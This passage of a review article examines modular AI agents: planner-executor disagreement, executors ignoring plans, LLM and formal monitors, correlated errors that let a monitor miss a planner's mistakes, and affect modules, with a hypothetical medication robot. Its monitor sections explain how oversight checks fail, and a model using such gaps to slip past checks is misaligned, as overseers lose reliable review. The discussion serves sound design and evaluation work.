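It is less clear how many failures the mismatches cause. GPT-5.6 Sol also classified the failed attempts, and found a mismatch in 85.0% of them, disobedience in 31.1%, and a lack of ability in 8.4%. The 85.0% is hard to interpret because mismatches were almost as common in the fully obedient attempts, which included successes. The experiment with added facts is better evidence of a causal effect, since it changed only the executor's information. But correct facts remove the executor's errors as well as its disagreement with the planner, so the experiment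 doesn't show how much harm the disagreement alone does.

### Pausing to compare readings

Li and colleagues' remedy, ConPAct, pauses the game whenever the forms differ. It sends both models the disputed fields with both answers, without assuming either is right. The executor looks again and replies first, then the planner does the same, and either can change its answers or its decision. They have up to three rounds to agree on every field. The game then continues with the executor's latest reply.

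In one case, the planner correctly located a box directly above the player and set the subgoal of moving left and then up to stand beside it. The executor read the cell above as empty and moved up, which pushed the box against the wall. With ConPAct, the program found that the two models' forms differed on the neighbouring cells before the executor could move. The executor looked again, found the box and withdrew the move, and the two models then completed the subgoal.

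ConPAct raised success on Sokoban by 3.7 to 11.5 percentage points across four pairings of models. For GPT-5.6 Sol with Terra as executor, success rose from 75.1% to 86.6% on Sokoban and from 38.6% to 54.4% on MiniGrid. On 361 desktop computer tasks, ConPAct beat the better of two simpler methods by only about one point. It used about a third more output text per attempt than the ordinary design, but made no more calls to the models.

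Agreement alone doesn't explain the gains. Li and colleagues also tried resampling both models' answers after a mismatch, up to three times, and keeping the first pair that agreed. For Sol and Terra, this gave a success rate of 74.9% on Sokoban, no better than leaving the mismatches alone. Another version let only the executor revise its answer, which settled 37.7% of the mismatches. A third asked both models to review their answers without telling them which fields were in dispute, which settled 90.8%. Yet the success rates of these two versions were almost the same, at 83.4% and 83.2%. The gains seem to come from looking at the screen again, and the number of mismatches settled is a poor guide to how much the agent improves.

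Discussion can also produce a shared error. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models on examples of planners and executors correcting each other, then compared their forms with the true state of the board. For the 32-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, discussion reduced the share of mismatched pairs by 6.1 points, 4.8 from correct agreement and 1.3 from agreement on a wrong answer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the reduction was 7.9 points, including 2.8 from shared errors. New shared errors therefore made up about a fifth of the net reduction for the larger model and about a third for the smaller one, and the same check can no longer detect them.

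The mismatch rate also depends on the set-up. In the ConPAct tests with correction switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles had mismatches in 25.6% of Sokoban handoffs and 12.4% of MiniGrid handoffs, well below the 41.6% in the first set of runs. ConPAct lets the planner attach an explanation to its subgoal and gives both roles the same recent frames, which may account for some of the difference. Designers therefore can't assume that a rate measured with one interface will apply to another.

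### An executor that ignores its plan

Two modules can agree about the scene while one hardly uses the other's output. Xie and colleagues found this when they tested their planner and executor on LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks. They replaced the target in each waypoint with the arm's current position and left the images, the instruction and the duration unchanged.

The executor generates a movement by gradually refining random noise, so its movements vary a little even when its inputs stay the same. Xie and colleagues used this variation as a yardstick. Their measure of sensitivity is

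S = median ‖a(q′, ε) − a(q, ε)‖ / median ‖a(q, ε′) − a(q, ε)‖

where a is the movement, q is the original target, q′ is the erased one, and ε and ε′ are two draws of the noise. The top of the fraction is the change from erasing the target, and the bottom is the change from redrawing the noise.

S was 0.6%, so the target had almost no influence. By comparison, swapping the main camera image changed the movement by 281% of the yardstick, and swapping the instruction changed it by 158%. In 500 attempts at LIBERO's long tasks, the success rate was 91.0% with or without targets in the waypoints. These figures come from the version with faster decoding, so faster planning didn't make the executor use the plan.

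This happens because the executor learns by imitating recorded demonstrations, in which the images and the instruction are usually enough to determine where the arm goes next. The executor can therefore predict the correct movement without the target, and training rewards accurate predictions regardless of which input they come from.

This could be dangerous if the plan contains a restriction that the executor's other inputs lack. Suppose the ethics module forbids a second dose, and the planner sets waypoints that lead away from the tablets. An executor that still receives the image of the tablets and the user's request might reach for them anyway. Comparing the modules' forms would not reveal the problem, since both modules could describe the scene correctly.

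Xie and colleagues first tried to strengthen the plan's influence by feeding the displacement from the current position to the target into every layer of the executor. Because this displacement is roughly the sum of the movements the executor is learning to predict, the executor came to rely on it too much and responded much less to the images. It could not correct itself along the way, so it failed at most of the tasks.

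The final version limits this influence in three ways. During training, it adds noise to the targets, so that the executor has to check them against the images, and it withholds 15% of the targets. The displacement also affects only the early, coarse stages of refining a movement. The table compares the three versions on LIBERO's long tasks.

| How the executor receives the target | Sensitivity to erasing it | Response to a changed image, relative to the first version | Success rate | Success lost when it is erased |
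|---|---|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary input | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 0 points |
| Also in every layer, without limits | 348% | 27% | 15% | 14 points |
| Also in every layer, with limits | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled because the second version used the older decoding method. Xie and colleagues also trained each version only once. On the real robot, the final version succeeded in 51 of 60 trials and the first version in 46, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

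The erasure test is still worth copying, because a high success rate can't show whether a plan has any effect. But the test needs all its measurements, because ranking the versions by sensitivity alone would have put the second one first, even though it failed 85% of the time.

### Matching words to movements

When a planner sends its subgoals as sentences, a person can read them to learn what the robot is about to do, but only if the robot's movements match the words. In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to score this match. They used Language Table, a dataset in which a robot arm pushes coloured blocks around a table and people described each step.

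The planner in their system turns a general instruction, such as "put all the blocks in a vertical line", into a specific one, such as "move the green circle near to the green star". The executor then produces an eight-step movement. The scoring model converts the image and movement into one vector and the sentence into another. In training, it learned to place the two vectors close together for matching pairs and farther apart for other pairs.

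To improve the planner, Wulff and colleagues sampled several pairs, each a sentence and a movement, for the same situation and scored each pair. They then trained the planner to prefer the sentence from the highest-scoring pair over the one from the lowest-scoring pair. This requires no further human descriptions. But because only the planner changes, it may learn to describe what the executor tends to do. That would remove a conflict between words and movements without making either more useful.

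The results don't show that alignment improved. The average error in the movements was 0.163 after this training and 0.164 for a planner trained only on human descriptions, with a standard deviation of 0.04 in both cases. The new planner's sentences also shared fewer words with the human ones, scoring 0.300 on a standard measure of word overlap, compared with 0.405 for the other planner. This is only weak evidence of worse sentences, since two different descriptions of a movement can both be right. The extra training lasted only 100 steps, at a low learning rate.

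When the executor received the original human sentences, its error was 0.158, hardly better than with the planner's sentences. Wulff and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that the planner's sentences are useful. But the executor also receives the image and the general instruction, so it may rely little on the specific sentence, just as Xie and colleagues' executor relied little on its targets. An erasure test on the sentences would help show which explanation is right.

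### Comparing predictions with what happens

The outcome of an action provides evidence that neither module had when the robot chose the action. *Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) studies this in world action models, which predict future images as well as actions. Some of these models first predict how the scene will look and then work out which actions would produce it, so the first part acts somewhat like a planner and the second like an executor.

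Ruan and colleagues compared each predicted image with the actual image after the robot acted, using the model's internal representations instead of pixels. They converted the difference into a consistency score, which is high when the prediction is accurate. They tested one model on simulated kitchen tasks and another on simulated two-arm tasks, and in both, successful attempts tended to score higher than failed ones.

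The score predicted success with an AUC of 0.77 for the kitchen model and 0.88 for the two-armed model. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. But Ruan and colleagues calculated these figures only for tasks in which successes had the higher average score, which makes the method look more reliable than it would be on a new task.

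In the remaining tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed attempts scored higher on average. Ruan and colleagues trace this to what they call background collapse. Once the robot gets stuck, the scene barely changes, so the model can predict the next image very accurately. If the tablet robot stood motionless in front of the dispenser, its predictions would be nearly perfect. A designer could guard against this by also measuring how much the scene changes, and treating a high score as a good sign only if the robot is making progress.

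A robot could also use consistency to choose between actions. The most direct method is to try each candidate action from the same starting point and keep the one whose result best matches its prediction. This requires returning to the starting point after each trial, which a simulator can do but a real robot often cannot, because it cannot always undo its actions. Ruan and colleagues therefore also tested a method that needs no trial runs. The model generates eight candidate actions, each with a predicted future, and averages the eight futures. The robot carries out the action whose predicted future is closest to the average.

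On the kitchen tasks, the success rate was 66.6% without selection, 67.3% with the averaging method and 68.0% with trial runs. With 1,200 attempts per method, differences this small could be due to chance. On the two-armed tasks, the averaging method raised success from 90.2% to 93.0%, which is more encouraging but based on only ten attempts per task.

Like other checks for agreement, the averaging method can't detect an error that all eight predictions share.

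## Does a separate monitor catch a language model's planning errors?

A monitor is a module that checks the outputs of other modules. It can test an action against the task's written rules, which helps when the other modules agree but are all wrong. In many recent agents the monitor is itself a language model, sometimes the same one that made the plan, so it may fail on the same cases as the planner.

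### Six modules made from one model

*Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) starts from the observation that language models planning a route through connected rooms often moved between rooms with no door between them. The models could still recognise that such a step was impossible when researchers asked about it separately.

Mondal and colleagues therefore built the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), which asks the model these questions separately at every step. Each of its six modules is GPT-4 with its own instructions and at most three worked examples. A later version appeared in Nature Communications in 2025 as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*.

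| Module | Job |
|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | Sets an intermediate goal |
| Actor | Proposes actions |
| Monitor | Checks each action against the rules and explains any violation |
| Predictor | Predicts the situation an action would lead to |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many steps would remain from there |
| Orchestrator | Checks whether the agent has reached the current goal |

Mondal and colleagues compare the Monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex, which is the brain's conflict monitor in Botvinick's theory. But MAP's Monitor checks for broken rules and doesn't measure competition between actions.

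Mondal and colleagues used the Tower of Hanoi as one of their tests. This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves one disk at a time from the top of a stack, never onto a smaller disk. GPT-4 had probably seen many descriptions of the puzzle in training, so the researchers disguised it. They replaced the pegs with lists A, B and C, and the disks with numbers, using 0 for the largest disk. A number can move only from the right-hand end of its list, and only to a list whose numbers are all smaller. The goal is to have 0, 1 and 2 in order in list C.

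The Monitor's instructions include a worked example of a rejection. List A is empty, B contains 1, and C contains 0 and 2. The proposed move is 0 from C to B. The Monitor first checks the position of 0 in C. Because 2 is to its right, the move breaks the first rule. The move also breaks the second rule, because 0 is not larger than 1, the largest number in B. The Monitor marks the move as invalid and sends its reasons to the Actor, which proposes another move.

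Suppose the Actor now proposes moving 2 to A or moving 2 to B. The Monitor accepts both moves because they are legal, although moving 2 to B achieves nothing. The other modules choose between them with a small tree search. The Predictor predicts the result of each move, the Actor proposes two further moves from each result, and the Evaluator estimates how far each of the four outcomes is from the goal. If 2 goes to A, the next move can take 1 to C, leaving only one move, whereas moving 2 to B leaves at least two after the next move. MAP therefore moves 2 to A if the Evaluator's estimates are right.

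If the Monitor hasn't accepted any move after ten exchanges with the Actor, MAP uses the Actor's last proposals anyway. A care robot would need a different rule, such as stopping and calling a person.

### What the Monitor did for GPT-4

The table gives Mondal and colleagues' results as percentages. Logistics and Mystery Blocksworld come from PlanBench, a collection of planning problems. In Logistics, the planner moves goods between cities by truck and aeroplane. In Mystery Blocksworld, it stacks blocks, but arbitrary words replace the names of the objects and actions. In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before each move.

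| Method | Hanoi, 3 disks: solved | Hanoi, 3 disks: invalid moves | Logistics: solved | Mystery Blocksworld: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 11 | 30 | 7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 with examples | 46 | 12 | 12 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 with chain of thought | 42 | 22 | 17 | 10.6 |
| MAP | 74 | 0 | 24 | 27.4 |
| MAP without TaskDecomposer | 50 | 0 | | |
| MAP without tree search | 32 | 0 | | |
| MAP without Monitor | 27 | 31 | | |

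Mondal and colleagues' ablations, which removed one module at a time, are good evidence that the Monitor prevented invalid moves. The share of invalid moves rose from 0% to 31% without the Monitor and stayed at 0% when either of the other modules was removed. Their claim that the Monitor is also the most important component for solving problems is less certain, because there were only 24 problems and the gap between solving 27% and 32% of them is about one problem.

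MAP's Monitor wasn't built to catch the kind of failures that remained. Mondal and colleagues examined the logs of one run, in which MAP failed on six problems. The Monitor made no mistakes, and the failures came from the TaskDecomposer, Actor and Evaluator. In all six, MAP made legal moves that brought it no closer to the goal, and in five it returned to a situation it had already been in. A monitor that kept a list of past situations could have caught the loops, but recognising that a legal move is useless takes some skill at planning.

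MAP ran without tree search on the PlanBench problems because the search took too much computation, and on Mystery Blocksworld it had no TaskDecomposer either. Most of the gain there must come from taking one step at a time, with the Monitor checking each step and the Predictor tracking the result. MAP also relied heavily on the worked examples, and solved only 8.2% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems without them.

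MAP used far more computation than the methods it beat. A three-disk problem took 148.6 calls to GPT-4 on average, while chain of thought took one. MAP also read about 109,000 tokens (fragments of words) per problem, compared with 1,300. The Monitor accounted for nearly a third of the calls and about half of the text that MAP generated. Much of this computation was avoidable, since a version that stored and reused earlier answers needed only 42 calls and solved 77% of the problems.

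### The same puzzles with newer models

GPT-4's scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1, on a set of 300 problems, solved 92% in ordinary Blocksworld but only 18% in a Mystery version. Reasoning models, which generate long intermediate working before answering, generally did better on both. One such model, QwQ-32B, typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of working to solve a Mystery problem.

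*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on the two PlanBench domains that Mondal and colleagues had used. Gemini 3 Flash, with no monitor or other help, solved 97.0% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems and 96.8% of the Logistics ones. GPT-5.4 solved 33.3% and 49.3%.

The GPT-5.4 result is strange because GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% over the study's four PlanBench domains, while the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. The models may have done different amounts of reasoning before they answered. The scoring is also imprecise. GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan matched a reference plan, and when it judged the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the Logistics score varied by 10 points. That variation is much too small to explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

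Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a stricter test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains and checked every plan with VAL, a program that simulates a plan and rejects it if a step is illegal or the goal isn't reached. The problems were much harder than PlanBench's. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench.

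| Planner | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

In the second column, random strings replaced all the names, much as in Mystery Blocksworld. Gemini 3.1 Pro still often recognised the underlying puzzle in four of the eight domains, so some of its success may depend on having seen similar puzzles in training. But in the other four domains it solved only seven fewer problems than with ordinary names. The language models used far more computation than Scorpion Maidu, which ran on a single processor core.

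Tower of Hanoi results follow the same trend. MAP's hardest version had four disks, and moving a stack of four between pegs takes at least 15 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) puts the limit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 at roughly seven or eight disks, which take at least 127 and 255 moves. La Malfa and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini solved 73% of their Hanoi problems unaided.

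These results weaken the original argument for MAP, that a model could recognise mistakes it didn't avoid. A reasoning model can propose a step, check it and drop it within a single answer. On small puzzles with clear rules, a Monitor like MAP's may now have few errors left to catch.

Harder or less familiar problems still produce plenty of errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025; since updated with plans from June to September 2026) found that 58.3% of invalid plans broke a rule with their first action. That average includes small open models as well as the strongest models. Gemma 4 26B, one of the small models, began a plan by using "pick up" on a block that was on top of another, but the rules allow that action only for blocks on the table.

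The strongest models' errors can be harder to detect. In Armony and colleagues' Satellite domain, 97% of GPT-6 Sol's plans followed all the rules, but only 39% were valid. More than half of its plans therefore broke no rules but didn't reach the goal. MAP's Monitor would have passed nearly all of the model's plans, because it checks only whether each action is allowed. To catch these errors, a monitor also has to check whether the plan reaches the goal.

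### Deciding when an answer is good enough

Checking every step wastes computation if most answers are correct. SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI, checks each answer and sends only the doubtful ones to a process that uses more computation. Francesca Rossi and her colleagues at IBM based it on the psychological theory that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one.

A fast solver, such as a language model, always answers first. A metacognitive module, which monitors the agent's own thinking, then assesses the answer. In *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?*, Brodsky's article for IBM's newsletter, Rossi says the process ends there if the answer is plausible and the stakes are low. Otherwise, the module can send the fast solver feedback and let it try again. If the answer is still inadequate, the module calls a slow solver, which often reasons with explicit rules.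 Rossi says one or two rounds of feedback are often enough.

A designer could make the final choice precise by comparing costs. Let e_F be the probability that the fast answer is wrong, e_S the probability that the slow answer would be wrong, L the harm from a wrong answer, and c the cost of running the slow solver. The slow solver is worth calling if

(e_F − e_S) L > c

Suppose e_F is 0.05, e_S is 0.01 and c is 0.5. If the user asks the tablet robot for music and a mistake would do 1 unit of harm, the expected benefit of calling the slow solver is 0.04, which is less than c, so the robot should use the fast answer. If she asks for her tablets and a mistake would do 1,000 units of harm, the expected benefit is 40, so the robot should call the slow solver. The fast solver is equally reliable in both cases, so the rule has to include the stakes as well as plausibility.

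SOFAI's weak point is that its metacognitive module has to estimate e_F, the probability of error. If the module estimates 0.01 for an answer that is wrong half the time, it will never call the slow solver, however high the stakes. Like MAP, SOFAI therefore needs a monitor that can recognise a bad answer.

*Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* tested SOFAI on finding a path through an environment with constraints. The combined system made better decisions than either solver alone and used fewer resources. In 2025, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues tested a version called SOFAI-LM, with an ordinary language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one. The tasks were correcting faulty code and colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. With feedback, the fast model often matched or beat the reasoning model and took much less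 time.

Those tasks suit the method unusually well because a short program can check whether two linked points have the same colour, or run corrected code on test cases, whereas no such program can tell whether the user has forgotten taking her tablets.

A separate metacognitive module can also be changed on its own, which is the practical advantage Parnas wanted from modules in general. Rossi pointed out that an organisation can use different evaluators for different jurisdictions and update them when its guidelines change, without retraining the solvers.

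### When the monitor makes the same mistakes

Errors are correlated if two modules tend to be wrong on the same cases. The share of steps with an uncaught error is

P(uncaught) = P(planner wrong) × P(monitor misses it, given that the planner is wrong)

Suppose the planner makes an error in 10% of steps. If the monitor misses 10% of those errors, 1% of steps contain an uncaught error, and if it misses 60%, 6% do. In a plan of 20 steps, the chance of at least one uncaught error is about 18% in the first case and 71% in the second, assuming that the steps are independent and the agent corrects every error the monitor catches. Without a monitor, the chance would be about 88%.

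The second factor in the formula concerns the planner's own errors, so testing a monitor on random mistakes inserted into good plans doesn't measure it. A monitor that catches 90% of those mistakes might catch only 40% of the ones the planner makes.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, each written by a separate team, and use the majority result. This works best if the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that they do in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

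Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million test cases. Six never failed, and the other 21 were right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed together. If the versions had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, there would have been only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. The programmers hadn't copied each other, so some inputs were probably hard for everyone.

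Eckhardt and Lee had shown a year earlier why this should be expected. Let θ(x) be the probability that an independently written program fails on input x. The probability that two such programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ(x)², which equals

(mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the joint error rate if the modules' errors were independent, and the variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. For example, suppose the robot's planner and monitor each err on 42% of steps in bad light and 2% in good light, and a fifth of all steps are in bad light. Each module then errs on 10% of steps overall. Even if neither module influences the other, they both err on about 3.6% of steps, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The monitor therefore misses more than a third of the planner's errors.

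Language models have more in common than Knight and Leveson's programmers did, because they often learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had four options and two models chose at random among the three wrong ones, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

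A monitor that works out its own answer and compares it with the planner's will miss an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. The share of errors it misses therefore depends on how often it is wrong when the planner is wrong, as well as on that 60%. If it were wrong in half of those cases, and gave the same answer as the planner in 60% of that half, it would miss 30% of the planner's errors. A monitor that only reads and approves the plan may do worse, because it never has to work out its own answer.

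*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that language models used as judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. It also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If this trend continues, it will be harder to get an independent check by using a different language model as the monitor, though the planner should also make fewer errors to catch.

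### Same model, another model or a formal checker

Using the same model as planner and monitor can work very well or very badly, depending on the task. In MAP, GPT-4 monitored plans made by GPT-4, and Mondal and colleagues found no monitoring mistakes in the logs they examined. GPT-4 was much worse at checking its own plans in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023). On 100 ordinary Blocksworld problems, it solved 40 without feedback and 55 when it criticised its own plans and tried again. It had approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were invalid. When VAL checked the plans instead, GPT-4 solved 88 problems.

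The difference is most likely due to how much is checked at once. MAP's Monitor checks a single move against two rules, and it is given an up-to-date description of the situation and a worked method for testing those rules. A model that checks a whole plan has to keep track of the situation through every step, just as it would to make the plan. Dividing a check into small questions probably makes the monitor's errors less like the planner's, even if both use the same model.

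A different model may have knowledge the planner lacks or better visual perception, but it still needs to be tested on errors the planner actually makes. A weak judge is a particular risk because, as La Malfa and colleagues warn, a language model may be unable to solve the task it is judging, in which case it can't reliably tell a correct solution from a wrong one.

A formal checker such as VAL avoids language models altogether. It needs a description of the problem in a formal language, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). This lists the facts that hold at the start, the goal, and each action's preconditions and effects. In the basic case, if sₜ is the set of facts that hold before action aₜ, the checker first confirms that all the action's preconditions are in sₜ. It then computes

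sₜ₊₁ = (sₜ − facts the action removes) ∪ facts the action adds

and goes on to the next action. The plan is valid if every action passes and the final set contains all the goals. This catches Gemma's attempt to pick up a block that wasn't on the table, and it also catches the legal plans that GPT-6 Sol left short of the goal. Each step takes little more than looking up a few facts, so a check costs far less than a call to a language model.

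| Monitor | Errors it is likely to share with the planner | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Same language model | Misreadings, gaps in knowledge, steps that are hard for that model | Anything that can be put into words |
| Another language model | Fewer of these, but still many hard cases | The same |
| Formal checker | Mistakes in the description of the situation or the rules | Only what the description covers |

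The checker's main weakness is the problem description it relies on. In La Malfa and colleagues' system, a language model translates the user's request into a description in PDDL, a planning language. A conventional planner then searches for a plan, and a validator reports errors so that the model can correct the description. With this system, GPT-5.4 solved all the Mystery Blocksworld and Logistics problems. Most of that gain probably comes from having a conventional planner do the search, so it doesn't measure what the validator adds.

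The same system lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on hard Sokoban levels from 78% to 20%. A faulty translation could cause such a drop. If the model leaves a constraint out of the description, neither the planner nor the validator will enforce it, and the resulting plan can be valid for the wrong problem.

The tablet robot could use a formal checker to enforce the rule that it may give the evening dose only if the user hasn't already had it. The checker would block any plan that broke this rule, however convincing the planner's reasoning was. But the checker relies on the robot's record of the dose. If the user forgets that she has taken it and the language module records "not taken" because she said so, the checker will approve a second dose. A better checker would do the same, so the robot would need other evidence, such as a dispenser's record of when somebody opened the compartment.

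## What does an affect module contribute to handling conflict?

A monitor can detect that a plan breaks a rule, but an agent that faces several problems at once also has to choose which to deal with first. An affect module could help by rating how much each problem matters to the agent's goals. In the tablet case, it would make the robot drop its cleaning schedule as soon as a double dose became possible.

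Research on emotion in machines covers three jobs that people often confuse. A robot displays emotion when it speaks in a soothing voice. It recognises emotion when it detects that the user is distressed. It regulates its own processing when its rating of an event changes what it does next. Only regulation changes how the robot handles a conflict, although recognition can supply some of the input. Without regulation, a cleaning robot could detect a user's distress and answer soothingly without changing its cleaning plan. Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence*, sorted 298 studies by main focus. Recognition accounted for 32%, expression for 30%, and internal appraisal and its effects for 25%, with surveys and foundational works making up the rest.

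### How appraisal works

According to appraisal theory in psychology, emotions depend on how people judge an event's significance for their goals, so the same event can frighten one person and excite another. Gratch and Marsella's *The Architectural Role of Emotion in Cognitive Systems* describes a program called EMA (for "emotion and adaptation") that makes such judgements explicitly. EMA keeps a shared record of the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and plans, with probabilities attached. Perception, planning and language contribute to this record. EMA then looks for every case where an action helps or hinders one of the agent's goals.

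In one example, an agent wants company and a friend has just moved away. EMA appraises two events, the loss of company and the chance to regain it by joining a club, and rates each on seven variables. The right-hand column applies these variables to the possible double dose.

| Variable | Question | Possible double dose |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Whose point of view? | The user's |
| Desirability | How good or bad would it be? | Very bad |
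| Likelihood | How probable is it? | Uncertain |
| Causal attribution | Who would deserve credit or blame? | The robot, if it hands over the tablets |
| Temporal status | Past, present or future? | Future |
| Controllability | Can the agent change the outcome? | Yes, by withholding the tablets |
| Changeability | Could someone or something else change it? | Yes, a visiting nurse could check |

EMA uses the ratings to assign each event an emotion with an intensity. It then selects a coping strategy, which sends instructions to the other modules. If the agent has control, EMA favours acting, planning or seeking information, so the robot might look for the missing tablets. If the agent has little control but the situation may change by itself, EMA favours waiting.

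If neither is likely, EMA changes the agent's own attitudes. It can drop an intention, make a goal less important or lower its estimate of how likely a bad outcome is, which Gratch and Marsella call denial. Denial makes sense in a model of people, but it would be dangerous in the tablet robot. If the robot couldn't reach anyone by phone, it might lower its estimate of the risk and hand over the tablets, removing the conflict between the request and the prohibition without any new evidence. A designer could leave out denial and keep the option to drop an intention, since giving up on an eight o'clock dose may well be the right response.

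Appraisal also has to keep up with events. In *EMA*, Marsella and Gratch (2009) analysed a video of an actor reacting to a pigeon that flew in through a window. In 2.6 seconds she seemed surprised, then afraid, raised her umbrella as if to hit the bird, and finally showed concern for it. Some theories explain such sequences with separate fast and slow appraisals. In the EMA model, appraisal is always fast, and the emotion changes because perception and reasoning keep updating the record that appraisal reads. One video isn't enough to show which account is right, and Marsella and Gratch acknowledge that models with several interacting processes, including theirs, are hard to falsify.

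Other designs connect emotion to action more directly. *EBDI*, by Jiang, Vidal and Huhns, adds emotions to a belief-desire-intention agent, which chooses intentions from its beliefs and desires. Primary emotions quickly change the priority of beliefs, and secondary emotions refine the decision if there is time. The simulated characters in *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) use a fixed table in which anger leads to combat, and fear and disgust lead to flight. This is simple and predictable, but a care robot that left the room at every threat would be useless. With EMA's controllability rating, the robot could respond to the same threat by searching, making a phone call or waiting.

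### PsychoAgent and emotional memories

Affect can also change which memories an agent considers. An agent built on a language model usually retrieves the stored memories closest in meaning to the present situation. This can miss a relevant event described in different words, such as an earlier medication error when the current conversation is about an empty box.

*PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this with two memory stores. For each significant event, the agent stores a factual record and an affective interpretation with a salience score between 0 and 1. To make a decision, it retrieves the ten factual memories closest in meaning to the situation. It also retrieves 30 affective memories by meaning, re-ranks them by salience and keeps the top ten. Selecting by meaning first should keep out memories that are intense but irrelevant.

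A single language model, the controller, receives all 20 memories along with the agent's personality, beliefs, relationships and current affective state, and generates the agent's speech and actions. It also proposes changes to the affective state. The program adds a tenth of each proposed change and keeps every value between 0 and 10, so moods build up gradually. Amanlou and colleagues call the controller conflict-aware because its prompt contains the competing pressures. But the design has no separate measure of conflict like the one in conflict-monitoring theory, so the controller has to detect any contradiction from the text of its prompt.

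The researchers tested retrieval in three invented scenarios. Sara finds an unpaid electricity bill that her partner dismisses, Emily's manager interrupts her and then praises a colleague for her idea, and Maya learns that a friend has shared her secret. Each scenario had 15 factual and 36 affective memories, and the researchers had marked ten of the affective ones in advance as critical to the conflict. One baseline kept both stores but chose affective memories by meaning alone. The other merged the stores and took the 20 memories closest in meaning.

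| Version | Share of critical memories retrieved | Average salience | Average similarity in meaning | Raters' average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PsychoAgent | 0.933 | 0.902 | 0.718 | 4.76 |
| Two stores, no re-ranking | 0.500 | 0.789 | 0.729 | 4.62 |
| One store | 0.667 | 0.792 | 0.734 | 4.60 |

The first two rows are the fairer comparison because those versions differ only in re-ranking. A test across all three versions found a difference in the retrieval of critical memories (p = 0.028). No pairwise comparison was significant, but none could have been, because the smallest p-value the pairwise test can produce with three scenarios is 0.25.

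A more serious problem is that the researchers' materials nearly guarantee the retrieval result. They gave the highest salience to almost exactly the memories they marked as critical. Sorting all 36 memories by salience and ignoring their meaning would retrieve ten, nine and nine of the critical memories, the same totals as PsychoAgent. The first stage also filters out only six memories. The experiment therefore confirms that sorting by salience retrieves salient memories, but it doesn't test whether an agent could assign useful salience values itself.

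Sorting memories by intensity can also leave out those that would help resolve the conflict. In Emily's scenario, it would drop the memory of a manager who changed his mind after she calmly presented benchmark evidence. This may be her most useful memory, because she has benchmark evidence in the current meeting too. In Maya's scenario, it would drop the memory of a sincere apology that repaired a friendship. Both are critical memories, but they are less intense than the painful ones, so the prompt can fill up with reasons to be upset.

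Five raters scored 27 responses, three from each version in each scenario, to test whether the retrieved memories improved behaviour. They did not know which version had produced each response. The full version had the highest average, but no pairwise difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (the smallest corrected p-value was 0.082). After adjustment for how each rater used the scale, the version without re-ranking scored slightly higher than the full version on sensitivity to the conflict (0.14 versus 0.11 standard deviations above average). Most scores were near the top of the scale, so a real benefit could have gone undetected. Amanlou and colleagues point out that the prompt also described the immediate conflict, so any version could respond sensibly without the right memories. They suggest hiding the trigger across several turns of conversation, which would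 be a much better test.

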